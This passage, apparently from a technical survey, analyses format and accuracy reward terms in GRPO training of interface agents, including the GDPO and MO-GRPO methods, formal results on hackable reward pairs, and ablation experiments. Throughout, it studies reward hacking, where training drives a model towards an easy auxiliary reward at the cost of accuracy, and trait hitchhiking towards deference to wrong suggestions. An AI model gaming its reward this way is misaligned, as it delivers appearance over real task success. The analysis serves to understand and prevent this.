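Leaving out the standard deviation, as the variant Dr.GRPO does, is a partial fix. In the two-reply example, totals of 0 and 1 then give advantages of ±0.5, while 0 and 2 give ±1. The format weight also has an effect again in groups with no correct reply. At α = 0.2, the six well-formed wrong replies get +0.05 instead of +0.58. The change doesn't affect which replies gain, since the condition α(1 − *f*) > β*c* does not depend on the standard deviation. It can also make the format signal too weak to learn from, as happened in the tool-calling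 runs of Liu and colleagues.

### Normalising each term separately

Their own remedy is Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO). It computes a separate advantage for each term *k* and adds the results afterwards, using the designer's weights *w*:

$$A_k^{(i)} = \frac{r_k^{(i)} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}, \qquad A^{(i)} = \sum_k w_k A_k^{(i)}$$

Here *r*ₖ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the reward that reply *i* earned from term *k*, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the replies in its group. A last step normalises these sums across the whole training batch, so that advantages do not grow as designers add terms. If a term is constant within a group, its numerator is 0 and it contributes nothing. The constant ε then prevents a division of zero by zero. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) mentions this case for a format reward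 that every reply earns.

In the two-reply example with equal weights, GDPO gives ±1.4142 when one reply earns both rewards and the other earns neither. It gives ±0.7071 when the replies differ only in format or only in accuracy, so an improvement in format alone still counts as much as an improvement in accuracy alone. Weights can now separate these two cases. With 0.2 for format and 0.8 for accuracy, the format comparison gives ±0.14 and the accuracy comparison ±0.57, before the batch step.

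For the group of eight, the calculation with equal weights runs as follows:

| Reply | Format advantage | Accuracy advantage | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | +0.58 | +2.65 | +3.22 |
| Well-formed, wrong | +0.58 | −0.38 | +0.20 |
| Malformed | −1.73 | −0.38 | −2.11 |

These sums look larger than GRPO's, but the batch step has not rescaled them yet. If this group were the whole batch, they would become +2.06, +0.13 and −1.35. GRPO with equal weights gives +1.88, +0.21 and −1.46, so GDPO moves some of the emphasis from format to accuracy, though the wrong replies at +0.13 are still reinforced.

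That is no accident of this group. Under GDPO, a well-formed wrong reply gains when

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} > \beta\sqrt{\frac{c}{1-c}}$$

With equal weights, this simplifies to 1 − *f* > *c*, which means that malformed replies must outnumber correct ones. This is the same as GRPO's condition, so separate normalisation changes how strongly GRPO reinforces a wrong reply in such a group, but not whether it does so.

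GDPO helps more in groups with no correct reply. The accuracy term is constant there, so it contributes nothing, and GDPO multiplies the format advantage by its weight *after* normalising it. At a weight of 0.2, the well-formed wrong replies get +0.12 and the malformed ones −0.35, a fifth of what GRPO gives them. The batch step divides every group by the same number, so it preserves this difference between groups if some other group in the batch contains a correct reply. If the model fails on every prompt in the batch, the weight cancels again. Even with GDPO, Liu and colleagues found in experiments that lowering the weight of a much easier reward often failed to make the model prioritise the harder one.

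Another of the paper's examples fails when the two rewards have equal weights. Three replies earn 1, 1 and 0 from the first reward and 0, 0 and 1 from the second, so all three totals are 1 and GRPO gives every reply an advantage of zero. The paper reports that GDPO would give non-zero advantages, but the second set of scores swaps the 1s and 0s of the first, so the normalised values are opposites and add up to zero. Li and colleagues prove in an appendix that this happens in any group where each reply earns exactly one of two rewards. Such a pattern is unlikely with format and accuracy, since every malformed reply would have to earn the accuracy point.

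### Variance, and what happens after saturation

An earlier paper arrived at nearly the same method from a different diagnosis. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, argue that GRPO favours whichever term varies most. They measure a term's influence by its correlation with the advantage:

$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of term *i* with its weight included, σ is the standard deviation of the total reward, and *X*ᵢ is the sum of the term's covariances with the other terms. The paper proves the formula for very large groups, and in a finite group it holds with that group's own variances. If the terms are uncorrelated, it reduces to σᵢ/σ. In the paper's example, two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of about 0.20 and 0.98. An algorithm following that advantage would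 mostly ignore the first reward.

For the group of eight, with weights of 0.2 for format and 0.8 for accuracy, the formula gives correlations of 0.49 for format and 0.96 for accuracy. Reversing the weights gives 0.98 for format and 0.39 for accuracy. Normalising each term separately and weighting them equally gives both terms a correlation of 0.78.

An easy reward term can dominate GRPO while the model is still learning it, but it loses influence as the model masters it, because its variance shrinks. This differs from the general claim that models pursue the easier reward. The variance of a yes-or-no term is its squared weight times *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of replies that earn it. That product is largest when half the replies succeed and falls to zero when all of them do. For the model with 60% valid format and 5% accuracy, format has about five times the variance of accuracy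 at equal weights. At 98% valid format and 30% accuracy, it has less than a tenth. GUI-R1's format reward converged early in training, so the period in which it could dominate would have been short.

Normalising each term separately weakens this automatic fading. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that GDPO in effect divides each term's weight by that term's standard deviation within the group. A term that varies only a little therefore gains weight, and its influence ends only when it stops varying completely.

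*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a weakness of GDPO and gives an example in which GDPO prefers the less correct of two replies. The same can happen with fractional scores. Suppose four replies score 0.20, 0.50, 0.44 and 0.80 for correctness and 0.97, 0.94, 1.00 and 0.97 for format. The second and third have equal totals, so GRPO with equal weights treats them alike. Before the batch step, GDPO gives the second an advantage of −1.34 and the third +1.20. Format is almost saturated, with an average of 0.97, yet the third reply's 0.06 lead in format outweighs the second's 0.06 lead in correctness.

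Format checks for interface agents usually give 0 or 1, which limits the effect. Olaleye and colleagues note that a 0-or-1 reward that varies within a group of four has a sample standard deviation of either 0.50 or 0.58, so dividing by it changes little. In a group of eight with four correct replies, three well-formed wrong ones and one malformed one, the well-formed wrong replies would get a positive advantage under GRPO only if format had more than 4 times the weight of accuracy. Under GDPO the threshold falls to about 2.6 times, still far above the ratios in the published designs.

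A more practical risk is that the software applies the weights before normalising each reward, which cancels them. MO-GRPO's advantage does not change when a designer multiplies one reward by a positive number. Ichihara and colleagues present this as a strength because it removes the need to tune scales, but it also means that a format weight of 0.1 written into the reward function has no effect, and format counts as much as accuracy. To keep the intended priority, developers have to apply the weights after normalisation, as GDPO does.

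## Formal results on when the easier term wins

The advantages in one group determine only one update. Over thousands of updates, an easy term may lose influence or come to dominate, depending partly on which other replies the model could learn to give. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies when two rewards can conflict, whatever the training method. Li and colleagues follow GRPO to the end of training in a small model with one easy reward and one hard one.

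### Hackable pairs of rewards

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a computer-use agent, the policy is the trained model. Let *J*₁(π) and *J*₂(π) be the average total rewards that a policy π earns under two reward functions. Skalse and colleagues call the two functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

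$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Two rewards are unhackable over a set of policies if no move from one policy, π, to another, π′, in the set raises the first reward and lowers the second.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the robot earns points only for the attic, the rewards are hackable, since cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms. If it earns points for the attic and the bedroom, the rewards are unhackable, provided the robot always makes the same choice of rooms.

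Allowing random choices removes that protection. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, averages 0.5 under both the training reward and the owner's reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0 from the training reward, but its work is worth 1 to the owner. The first robot therefore scores higher in training, even though the second is worth more to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general rule. When the set includes all randomised policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. The argument is easiest to follow for policies that can choose a plan at random at the start and then stick to it. Suppose two non-constant rewards are unhackable, and take a policy that is best under both and one that is worst under both. Mixtures of these two cover every value in between, so any third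 policy matches one mixture under the first reward and one under the second. If those mixtures differed, a mixture halfway between them would score higher than the third policy under one reward and lower under the other, which would make the rewards hackable. Each policy therefore matches the same mixture under both rewards, so the two rewards produce the same ranking.

The theorem also covers the set of all policies within a fixed distance of the best score, so it still applies when only high-scoring policies are considered. Unhackable pairs that rank policies differently exist when the set of policies is finite, as with policies that never randomise. A language model samples its replies and can change their probabilities gradually, so it is closer to the randomised case.

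A sum of format and accuracy is hackable with respect to accuracy alone. Suppose one agent gets half its actions right and writes malformed replies the rest of the time, while another always writes valid replies but gets only 40% of its actions right. If each term is worth one point, the first agent averages 1.0 and the second 1.4, so the less accurate agent gets the higher reward.

But an agent that is always right and always well-formed would earn 2, more than either. Two rewards can therefore be hackable and still have the same best policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict and that hacking is far from guaranteed when a pair is hackable. Predicting whether it will occur requires a model of which policies training can reach.

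### Three actions and two rewards

Li and colleagues build such a model for a single prompt. The primary reward is hard to earn, like accuracy, and the auxiliary reward is easy, like format. Each is either 0 or 1. The policy chooses among three actions, which stand for general ways of replying:

| Action | Neither reward | Auxiliary only | Primary only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *a*₀, does nothing useful | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
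| *a*₁, favours the auxiliary reward | 0 | 1 − η | 0 | η |
| *a*₂, favours the primary reward | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) | 0 | (1 − η)ρ | η |

The compatibility η is the chance that a reply earns both rewards, and it is the same for *a*₁ and *a*₂. The primary success rate ρ is the chance that *a*₂ earns the primary reward when it does not earn both, so a low ρ means a hard task.

A function *f* combines the two rewards into one number. The theorem requires *f* to be symmetric, meaning that earning only the primary reward is worth as much as earning only the auxiliary one, as in a sum with equal weights. It also requires that earning one reward be worth more than earning neither, and that earning both be worth at least as much as earning one.

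Theorem 1 states that if η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO drives the probability of *a*₁ to 1 from any starting point, even one that strongly favours *a*₂. The proof replaces each random update with its average over all the groups the policy might sample.

The difference between the two actions' expected rewards is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a_1}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{a_2}[f] = (1-\eta)(1-\rho)\big(f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big)$$

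With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and a plain sum, the auxiliary-favouring action *a*₁ always earns one point and earns a second 10% of the time, averaging 1.1. The primary-favouring action *a*₂ earns two points 10% of the time, one point 81% of the time and nothing 9% of the time, averaging 1.01. The gap of 0.09 matches the formula (0.9 × 0.1 × 1). Yet *a*₂ earns the primary reward 91% of the time and *a*₁ only 10% of the time. A small advantage in reliability outweighs a much larger difference in accuracy because the sum gives the same point for either kind of success.

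GRPO then amplifies *a*₁'s lead. Raising a reply's reward never lowers its advantage within the group, so *a*₁ has a higher average advantage than *a*₂ however often the policy currently produces each one. As *a*₁ becomes more likely, it also appears in more groups and receives more reinforcement.

The takeover can be slow and hard to see at first. With these values of η and ρ, Li and colleagues start the policy at 50% *a*₀, 5% *a*₁ and 45% *a*₂. The probability of *a*₂ rises at first, because both useful actions gain at the expense of *a*₀, so someone who stopped the calculation early would see accuracy improving. Later, *a*₁ takes over, reaching 99% after 10,235 updates with groups of eight.

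Whether this outcome counts as hacking depends on what the designer wants. Li and colleagues define multi-reward hacking as the case where every policy that maximises the combined reward does worse, by the designer's true standard, than some policy with a lower combined reward. If only the primary reward matters, choosing *a*₁ lowers accuracy by (1 − η)ρ, which is 0.81 in the example. This loss is positive whenever ρ is above 0, so the outcome is then hacking. If the designer also values the auxiliary reward, but gives it a smaller weight (*w*_A) than the primary reward (*w*_P), the outcome is hacking only when ρ*w*_P > *w*_A.

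Theorem 1 does not cover unequal training weights, so Li and colleagues calculated those cases numerically, mostly for η = 0, where no reply earns both rewards. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, *a*₂ wins if the ratio of auxiliary to primary weight is below ρ. With the division, *a*₂ wins at any ratio below 1 when ρ is at least 0.75. At ρ = 0.5, *a*₂ wins up to a ratio of 0.52 from a starting point dominated by *a*₂, but only up to 0.29 from one that favours *a*₁. At ρ = 0.2 or below, *a*₁ wins at every ratio they tried, down to 0.001, even from the start dominated by *a*₂. Most groups then contain no primary success, and in those groups the division cancels the auxiliary weight.

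The proof does not apply to MO-GRPO, which normalises the terms separately. In the numerical results for ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, MO-GRPO still moves to *a*₁ when η is below 0.18. Above 0.18, the outcome depends on the starting point.

### Whether interface agents fit the model

In the two-channel model, a reply can earn the primary reward without the auxiliary one. For an interface agent, that would be a reply that contains an accurate action but fails the format check. This can't happen if the accuracy term is zero for any reply the program can't parse and the format check only tests whether the reply can be parsed.

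Setting ρ = 0 removes the outcome from the model. Theorem 1 still holds and *a*₁ still wins, but both actions now have the same accuracy, η, so choosing the one with better format does not reduce accuracy.

The model also lacks an option that interface agents usually have, which is to give a correct click in the correct format. None of its actions earns both rewards with probability above η. Suppose a fourth action always earned the auxiliary reward and earned the primary one with probability κ. Under a plain sum, its expected reward would be 1 + κ, compared with 1 + η for *a*₁, so it would be the better action whenever κ was above η.

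More generally, let *F* be the share of an agent's replies that are well-formed and *C* the share that are accurate. With weights α for format and β for accuracy, the average reward is

$$J = \alpha F + \beta C, \qquad C \le F \le 1$$

The maximum summed reward is α + β, and an agent reaches it only if *C* = 1. If a correct, well-formed reply exists for every prompt and the model can learn to give it, the policy with the highest summed reward is also the most accurate. This holds for any positive weights, even if the format weight is much larger than the accuracy weight.

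The condition that the model can learn the reply matters. Suppose its only options are the two agents compared earlier, one right half the time and malformed otherwise, the other always valid and right 40% of the time. This could happen if longer reasoning improved the model's choices but often ran past the token limit. The always-valid agent scores higher on the sum whenever 0.5α > 0.1β, which means the format weight is more than a fifth of the accuracy weight.

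Under strict parsing, the more accurate an agent is, the fewer format points it can lose. An agent that is right 95% of the time can have at most 5% malformed replies, so it can lose at most 0.05α in format points. With equal weights, only an agent that is at least 90% accurate could outscore it.

### Slow learning instead of a wrong optimum

Training may take a long time to find the most accurate policy, or may end before finding it, even when that policy has the highest reward. The format term can contribute to this delay. Suppose a model answers one prompt with a malformed reply 40% of the time, a well-formed wrong reply 59% of the time and a correct reply 1% of the time. Format and accuracy are each worth one point, so the three replies earn 0, 1 and 2 points, and the average reward is 0.61.

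The exact policy gradient, which Li and colleagues use as a reference for GRPO, changes the model's score for each reply in proportion to

$$\pi_j\,(r_j - \bar r)$$

where π*ⱼ* is the reply's probability, *r*ⱼ its reward and *r̄* the average reward. For the wrong reply this is 0.59 × 0.39, or about 0.23. For the correct one it is 0.01 × 1.39, or about 0.014. The correct reply has the better reward, but the wrong one is so much more common that its score rises over 16 times as fast.

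If the model keeps learning in small steps, the probability of the correct reply falls from 1% to just under 0.3% before it recovers. Without the format term, it would rise from the start. Mei and colleagues proved in 2020 that following the exact gradient leads to the option with the highest expected reward from any starting point that gives every option some probability, so the correct reply eventually wins.

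Real training can stall because it relies on samples. If 1% of replies are correct, a group of eight contains a correct reply about 8% of the time. At 0.3%, this falls to about 2%. Once the model has learned the format, a group with no correct reply gives no signal, so further progress may depend on sampling a correct reply, which the format term has made rarer.

That calculation treats the three replies as unrelated, which is too pessimistic. In a real reply, the tags are largely separate from the choice of where to click, and learning the tags also makes the correct reply more likely. Suppose the model chooses format and action independently, with probability *F* of valid format and probability *q* of the right action. The average reward is then α*F* + β*Fq*. Its gradient with respect to the model's score for the right action is

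$$\beta F q(1-q)$$

The format weight α does not appear in the learning signal for the action, but under this assumption the format term still helps the model learn the action faster. Better format increases *F*, so more of the right actions earn points. Going from 60% to 100% valid replies increases the signal by two thirds.

A language model is somewhere between these cases, because the same parameters produce the tags and the action. GRPO also adds a form of competition that neither calculation includes, since it rescales the total reward in each group. An equation from evolutionary biology gives a way to measure this. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, apply the Price equation to language models. For any fixed property *s* of a reply, such as being accurate, the change in its average level *T* over one update is

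$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Here ω is the reply's probability after the update divided by its probability before. A property becomes more common if the replies that have it tend to gain probability.

If an update changes each reply's probability in proportion to its advantage, accuracy grows in proportion to the covariance between advantage and accuracy. In a group with one correct reply, five well-formed wrong ones and two malformed ones, this covariance is 0.33 with no format term. It falls to 0.32 with weights of 0.2 for format and 0.8 for accuracy, to 0.23 with equal weights, and to 0.13 with weights of 0.8 for format and 0.2 for accuracy. The format term therefore slows the growth of accuracy in this group by 4% to about 60%, depending on its weight. The slowdown ends once every reply is well-formed.

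Format points can also strengthen habits unrelated to format. If a model's well-formed replies happen to click near the centre of the screen more often than its malformed ones, rewarding valid syntax will also favour central clicks. Soubki and colleagues call the growth of such unrewarded properties trait hitchhiking. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic, where each question included a suggested answer and the reward depended only on correctness. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The Price equation closely tracked this change. The experiment supports the mechanism, but it measured deference to suggestions and so doesn't show how large the effect is for format.

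### When accuracy no longer implies format

Under a lenient parser, earning accuracy points no longer implies earning format points, because a malformed reply can still be marked correct. An agent that is always right but never uses the tags would then earn β, the accuracy weight. One that always uses the tags but is right 5% of the time would earn α + 0.05β, where α is the format weight. If both weights are 1, the second agent gets the higher reward, 1.05 to 1. Under strict parsing, the first agent would earn nothing, so its reward would not reflect its accuracy.

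An agent that was always right and used the tags would still earn the most reward, so leniency alone does not make the wrong policy optimal. Leniency becomes a problem when the model cannot easily do both, and the format rule may itself cause this if following it makes the model less accurate.

Compulsory reasoning is the most likely example, because UI-R1 reports better results on simple clicks after the think tags were removed. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it answers directly and 80% of the time when it has to reason first. The format check requires think tags, but the program can read the action without them. A direct answer then earns 0.9β on average, and a reasoned one earns α + 0.8β. Reasoning gets the higher reward whenever α is more than 0.1β.

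Very small format weights are enough for this. With the *PRO-CUA* baseline's weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the direct answer would average 0.81 and the reasoned one 0.82. With ColorAgent's weights of 0.2 and 1, the averages would be 0.9 and 1.0. Training longer would not fix this, because the reasoned answer would earn the higher reward in both cases despite being less accurate.

A stricter parser would not recover the lost accuracy. If the parser rejected every reply without think tags, the direct answer would earn nothing from either term, and the model would still learn to reason first. Removing the format term would make no difference, because the accuracy term would also require the tags. To detect this loss, researchers have to vary both the required format and the format weight, then compare accuracy under a parser that accepts replies with or without the tags.

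### Why a format bonus is not potential-based shaping

Designers often add small rewards to guide learning, and there is a well-known way to do so without changing which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that potential-based shaping has this property. The designer assigns a number Φ(*s*), called a potential, to every state *s*. A step from *s* to *s*′ then earns the extra reward

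$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. If γ = 1, the potentials of all intermediate states cancel when the extra rewards are added up. What remains is the final state's potential minus the initial state's. Final states have a potential of 0, so every attempt from the same starting point receives the same extra total, −Φ(*s*₀). Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other form of extra reward, if it depends only on states and actions, can guarantee this in every environment.

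A format bonus is not potential-based shaping. In single-step training, every reply to a screenshot starts from the same state and ends the episode. The state after the reply is final, so its potential must be 0 whether or not the reply is well-formed. Potential-based shaping would therefore give every reply the same amount, whereas a format bonus gives more to the well-formed ones.

A genuine shaping reward would have no effect under GRPO here anyway, because adding the same amount to every reply's reward in a group doesn't change the advantages. The same is true of whole attempts at a task if they begin in the same state and the algorithm compares only their undiscounted totals. Shaping can affect learning only if the algorithm also uses the rewards of individual steps.

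A format bonus on every turn of a long task can also make failure score higher than success, even when a correct result requires valid format. With 0.1 for each well-formed reply and 1 for completing the task, a failure after 30 valid turns would earn twice as much as a success in five, much as with the step credit in the iPhone training run. The highest-scoring policy is to complete the task on the last permitted turn. Potential-based shaping would cancel the format points by the end of the attempt. WildAWM instead checks every turn but applies the format penalty at most once per attempt, so extra turns earn no extra format credit.

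## Experiments on interface agents that change the format term

If the calculations are right, a format term has most of its effect early in training, while the model is still learning to write valid replies. The direct test is to train the same interface agent several times and change only the format term. Two published experiments come close. Luo and colleagues varied the format weight in GUI-R1, and accuracy was lower when the weight was higher. Wang and colleagues trained WildAWM without its format penalty, and its average score dropped slightly.

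### Three weightings of GUI-R1

Luo and colleagues made their comparison with the 3-billion-parameter version of GUI-R1, which starts from the open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Half of the 3,000 training examples came with an instruction for a single step, and half came only with the goal of a longer task. They trained the model on these examples for nine epochs.

The tests use recorded steps from two phone benchmarks, AndroidControl-High and GUI-Odyssey, which focuses on tasks that move between apps. In both, the model receives the goal, the current screenshot and the earlier actions, and predicts the next action. Each benchmark has three scores: the share of steps with the right action type, the accuracy of the click positions, and step success, which requires both the action and its arguments to be right. The overall score is the average of all six scores.

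| Format weight | Accuracy weight | AndroidControl-High, step success | GUI-Odyssey, click position | GUI-Odyssey, step success | Overall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 46.55 | 41.52 | 41.33 | 49.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 46.62 | 37.44 | 35.66 | 47.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 45.44 | 34.46 | 32.49 | 46.48 |

The maximum score is 3 for accuracy and 1 for format, so format makes up about 8% of the maximum reward in the first row, 25% in the second and 57% in the third.

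Most of the decline is on GUI-Odyssey, where step success falls from 41.33% to 32.49%, while step success on AndroidControl-High hardly changes. Luo and colleagues argue that because the format reward converges early, a larger accuracy weight puts more emphasis on correct answers. Taken at face value, the sweep shows the format term displacing the accuracy term.

However, all six scores in the last row match, to two decimal places, those the same paper gives for UI-R1-3B, which another team trained on other data. Two separately trained models would almost never agree this closely on six measures, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error. The last row also gives an overall score of 46.48, but the numbers beside it average 46.35. Perhaps 46.48 comes from the real run and someone pasted the wrong individual scores next to it. In that case, the overall decline would still be valid,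 but the figure of 32.49% would not.

Comparing the first two rows is safer. Raising the format weight from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the overall score by 2.0 points and step success on GUI-Odyssey by 5.7. But the GUI-Odyssey score in the first row, 41.33%, looks unusually high. The 7-billion-parameter GUI-R1 beats the smaller model on the other five measures, but reaches only 38.79% on this one. If the smaller model's score was high by chance, the sweep exaggerates the harm from a heavier format weight. Luo and colleagues report no repeat runs, so readers can't tell how much the score varies by chance.

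Their explanation is also incomplete. Once every reply in a group is valid, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the accuracy weight, and all three weightings give the same advantages. The format reward converged early in the nine passes through the data, so the three runs should have had nearly the same learning signal for most of training. A real difference would have to come from the early phase, or from later groups that still contained a malformed reply. That is possible, since early updates affect which replies the model samples later, but it is harder to see why a general delay in learning actions would lower the score by 5.7 points on one benchmark and not at all on the other.

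The lowest format weight in the sweep was 0.2, so the experiment cannot show whether GUI-R1 needed a format term at all.

### WildAWM without its format penalty

Wang and colleagues used a much larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on successful attempts by a stronger model, GLM-5.2, using a set of 100 tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on 208 other tasks, for up to 64 updates. For the comparison, they left out the reward of −1 for a format failure.

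| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks | With penalty | Without penalty | Change |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WebArena | Self-hosted websites | 226 | 67.26 | 58.85 | −8.41 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Linux desktop | 99 | 49.22 | 40.83 | −8.39 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Live websites | 300 | 80.77 | 77.91 | −2.86 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Long desktop workflows | 108 | 21.73 | 19.31 | −2.42 |
| CUA-Gym | Synthetic web and desktop tasks | 200 | 65.95 | 66.43 | +0.48 |
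| QwenClawBench | Personal-assistant tasks | 100 | 61.44 | 62.17 | +0.73 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Linux-compatible tasks | 99 | 26.31 | 30.93 | +4.62 |
| ClawEval | Online services and professional workflows | 300 | 54.67 | 61.00 | +6.33 |
| Average | | | 53.42 | 52.18 | −1.24 |

Four scores fell without the penalty and four rose. The average fell by 1.24 points, compared with 2.25 points when the researchers removed the partial credit for meeting some of a task's criteria and 5.31 points when they removed the initial fine-tuning.

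A difference of 1.24 points could easily be due to chance. The loss on WebArena is 19 tasks out of 226, and the gain on ClawEval is 19 out of 300. If the two models' results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 points on WebArena, up to 7 on OSWorld-Verified, where the researchers tested only 99 tasks, and just under 2 for the eight-benchmark average. These estimates are probably too high, because both models attempted the same tasks, but they leave out variation between training runs. Wang and colleagues report no repeats of this comparison.

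Part of the gain on ClawEval comes from its pass threshold. An attempt passes if it scores at least 0.75, and the table gives the pass rate. The mean score was almost the same in both runs, 69.45 with the penalty and 69.89 without, so the model trained without the penalty mostly got more attempts just over the threshold. If the average used ClawEval's mean score rather than its pass rate, removing the penalty would lower the average by about 2.0 points.

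The results partly fit the researchers' conjecture that format matters most for graphical interfaces. Scores fell on the two benchmarks that use real or realistic websites and on the two OSWorld benchmarks, but not on QwenClawBench, which gave the agent no tools for operating a screen. However, scores stayed level on CUA-Gym, which the researchers included to test graphical skills. Across the eight benchmarks, only 1.6% of the fully trained agent's tool calls used graphical tools, down from 16.3% for the base model. The agent had learned to do most of its work in other ways, such as through the command line, and those calls have to parse too, so the conjecture does not explain why the web and desktop benchmarks in particular declined.

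WildAWM's format term may also take a long time to saturate, because one malformed reply fails the whole attempt. GLM-5.2 averaged 80 model calls per task on the synthetic tasks. A model whose replies were valid 99% of the time would write 80 valid replies in a row in only about 45% of attempts. Improving its format therefore also helps a model complete more tasks, so the easier and harder terms compete less than when a model answers a single screenshot.

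Overlong replies, which count as format failures, may account for much of the penalty's effect. After the initial fine-tuning, 24.3% of test episodes contained a reply of at least 8,000 tokens, near the limit. After reinforcement learning with the penalty, this fell to 9.1%, close to GLM-5.2's 7.4%. Wang and colleagues don't report the figure for the run without the penalty, so it is unclear whether the penalty caused the drop.

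### GUI-Eyes and GuirlVG

Two other studies changed the weights or rules of a composite reward, but neither isolates the format term.

*GUI-Eyes* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to find interface elements in two stages. The model first makes a guess and decides whether to crop or zoom the screenshot, then gives its answer. The reward has an accuracy term for the final click, a format term, and a tool term that gives credit for looking in the right area. The researchers trained the model on 3,000 examples under five sets of weights for these terms and tested it on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of high-resolution screenshots from professional software.

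| Accuracy weight | Tool weight | Format weight | ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 43.2 |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 44.5 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 44.8 |
| 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 42.6 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 41.2 |

The sweep does not test the format weight, which is 0.1 in every row. It does show that moving weight from an auxiliary term to accuracy can make a model less accurate. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points when the accuracy weight was raised from 0.6 to 0.7 and the tool weight was lowered. The tool term gives partial credit for getting near the target, which helps the model learn where to click. A format term contains no information about the target, so an auxiliary term's effect depends on what it rewards as well as its weight.

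The main result of 44.8% came from the best setting. Chen and colleagues compared the weights on the same benchmark they used for that result, so the figure is somewhat optimistic.

Kang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *GuirlVG*, replaced a strict format rule with a lenient one that gives partial credit. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to locate interface elements, weighting format and accuracy equally. Under the strict rule, one missing tag reduced the format score to 0. The lenient rule bases half of the format point on the opening and closing think tags, and the other half on the answer tags and the right number of coordinates. After 500 training steps, accuracy on ScreenSpot was 79.2% with the strict rule and 79.9% with the lenient one.

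The lenient version's prompt also no longer asked for JSON, and its accuracy term accepted any numbers it could extract from the reply. A reply with the right coordinates in the wrong notation could now earn credit for accuracy. The gain of 0.7 points could therefore come from the accuracy term, the prompt or the partial credit for tags.

The 0.7-point difference is also small compared with other effects in the same paper. When Kang and colleagues later increased the number of replies in a group from six to eight, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 83.9%. They had not expected this, since a larger group should give a better estimate of the average reward. Because an ordinary training setting can change accuracy this much, the difference between a single pair of runs is very weak evidence.

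Changing the accuracy term made a larger difference. Under the lenient format rule, the model initially drew a box and earned the accuracy reward if the box overlapped the true box enough. When the researchers had it predict a point instead and rewarded any point inside the target, ScreenSpot accuracy rose from 79.9% to 83.4%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on correct answers without a reward, reached 82.6%. Both the box and point rewards included a format term, so that term did not prevent the improvement.

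### When the required format lowers accuracy

The required format can also lower accuracy directly, and for interface agents the main suspect is compulsory reasoning.

Lu and colleagues compared several ways of training their 3-billion-parameter model, each with eight passes through the data. Some versions reasoned between think tags and others gave only the answer. An intermediate version had the extra reward term for length, which favours short correct replies. They tested the versions on ScreenSpot-Pro and ScreenSpot-V2, a corrected edition of ScreenSpot.

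| Training | ScreenSpot-V2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | Reasoning in replies |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Reasoning, first version (UI-R1-3B) | 85.4 | 17.8 | Long |
| Reasoning, second version | 85.7 | 29.8 | Long |
| Reasoning with length term | 87.3 | 30.8 | Short |
| Direct answers | 86.4 | 32.1 | None |
| Direct answers, then length term | 87.7 | 31.6 | None |
| Length term, then direct answers | 89.5 | 33.5 | None |

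The first and last rows differ by almost 16 points on ScreenSpot-Pro, but most of that gap is unrelated to think tags, since the second reasoning version already scores 12 points higher than the first. Compared with direct answers, reasoning in that second version lowers the score by 0.7 points on ScreenSpot-V2 and 2.3 on ScreenSpot-Pro. The 2.3-point difference is modest, about 36 of ScreenSpot-Pro's 1,581 items, and Lu and colleagues report only one result for each version.

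The best model first learned with reasoning and the length term, then switched to direct answers. It beat the model that gave direct answers throughout by 3.1 points on ScreenSpot-V2 and 1.4 on ScreenSpot-Pro. A required format may therefore help a model learn even if the model doesn't need it after training.

These results are the opposite of the finding that led Lu and colleagues to require think tags. That finding came from testing the base model before any reinforcement learning, and what helps a model under a given prompt at that stage may not help after training.

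Even a small format weight could have kept the model from switching to direct answers by itself. With the *PRO-CUA* baseline's weights, answering directly would gain about 0.02 in reward for the extra 2.3 points of accuracy but lose 0.1 for the missing tags. Lu and colleagues found the more accurate option by changing the required format themselves.

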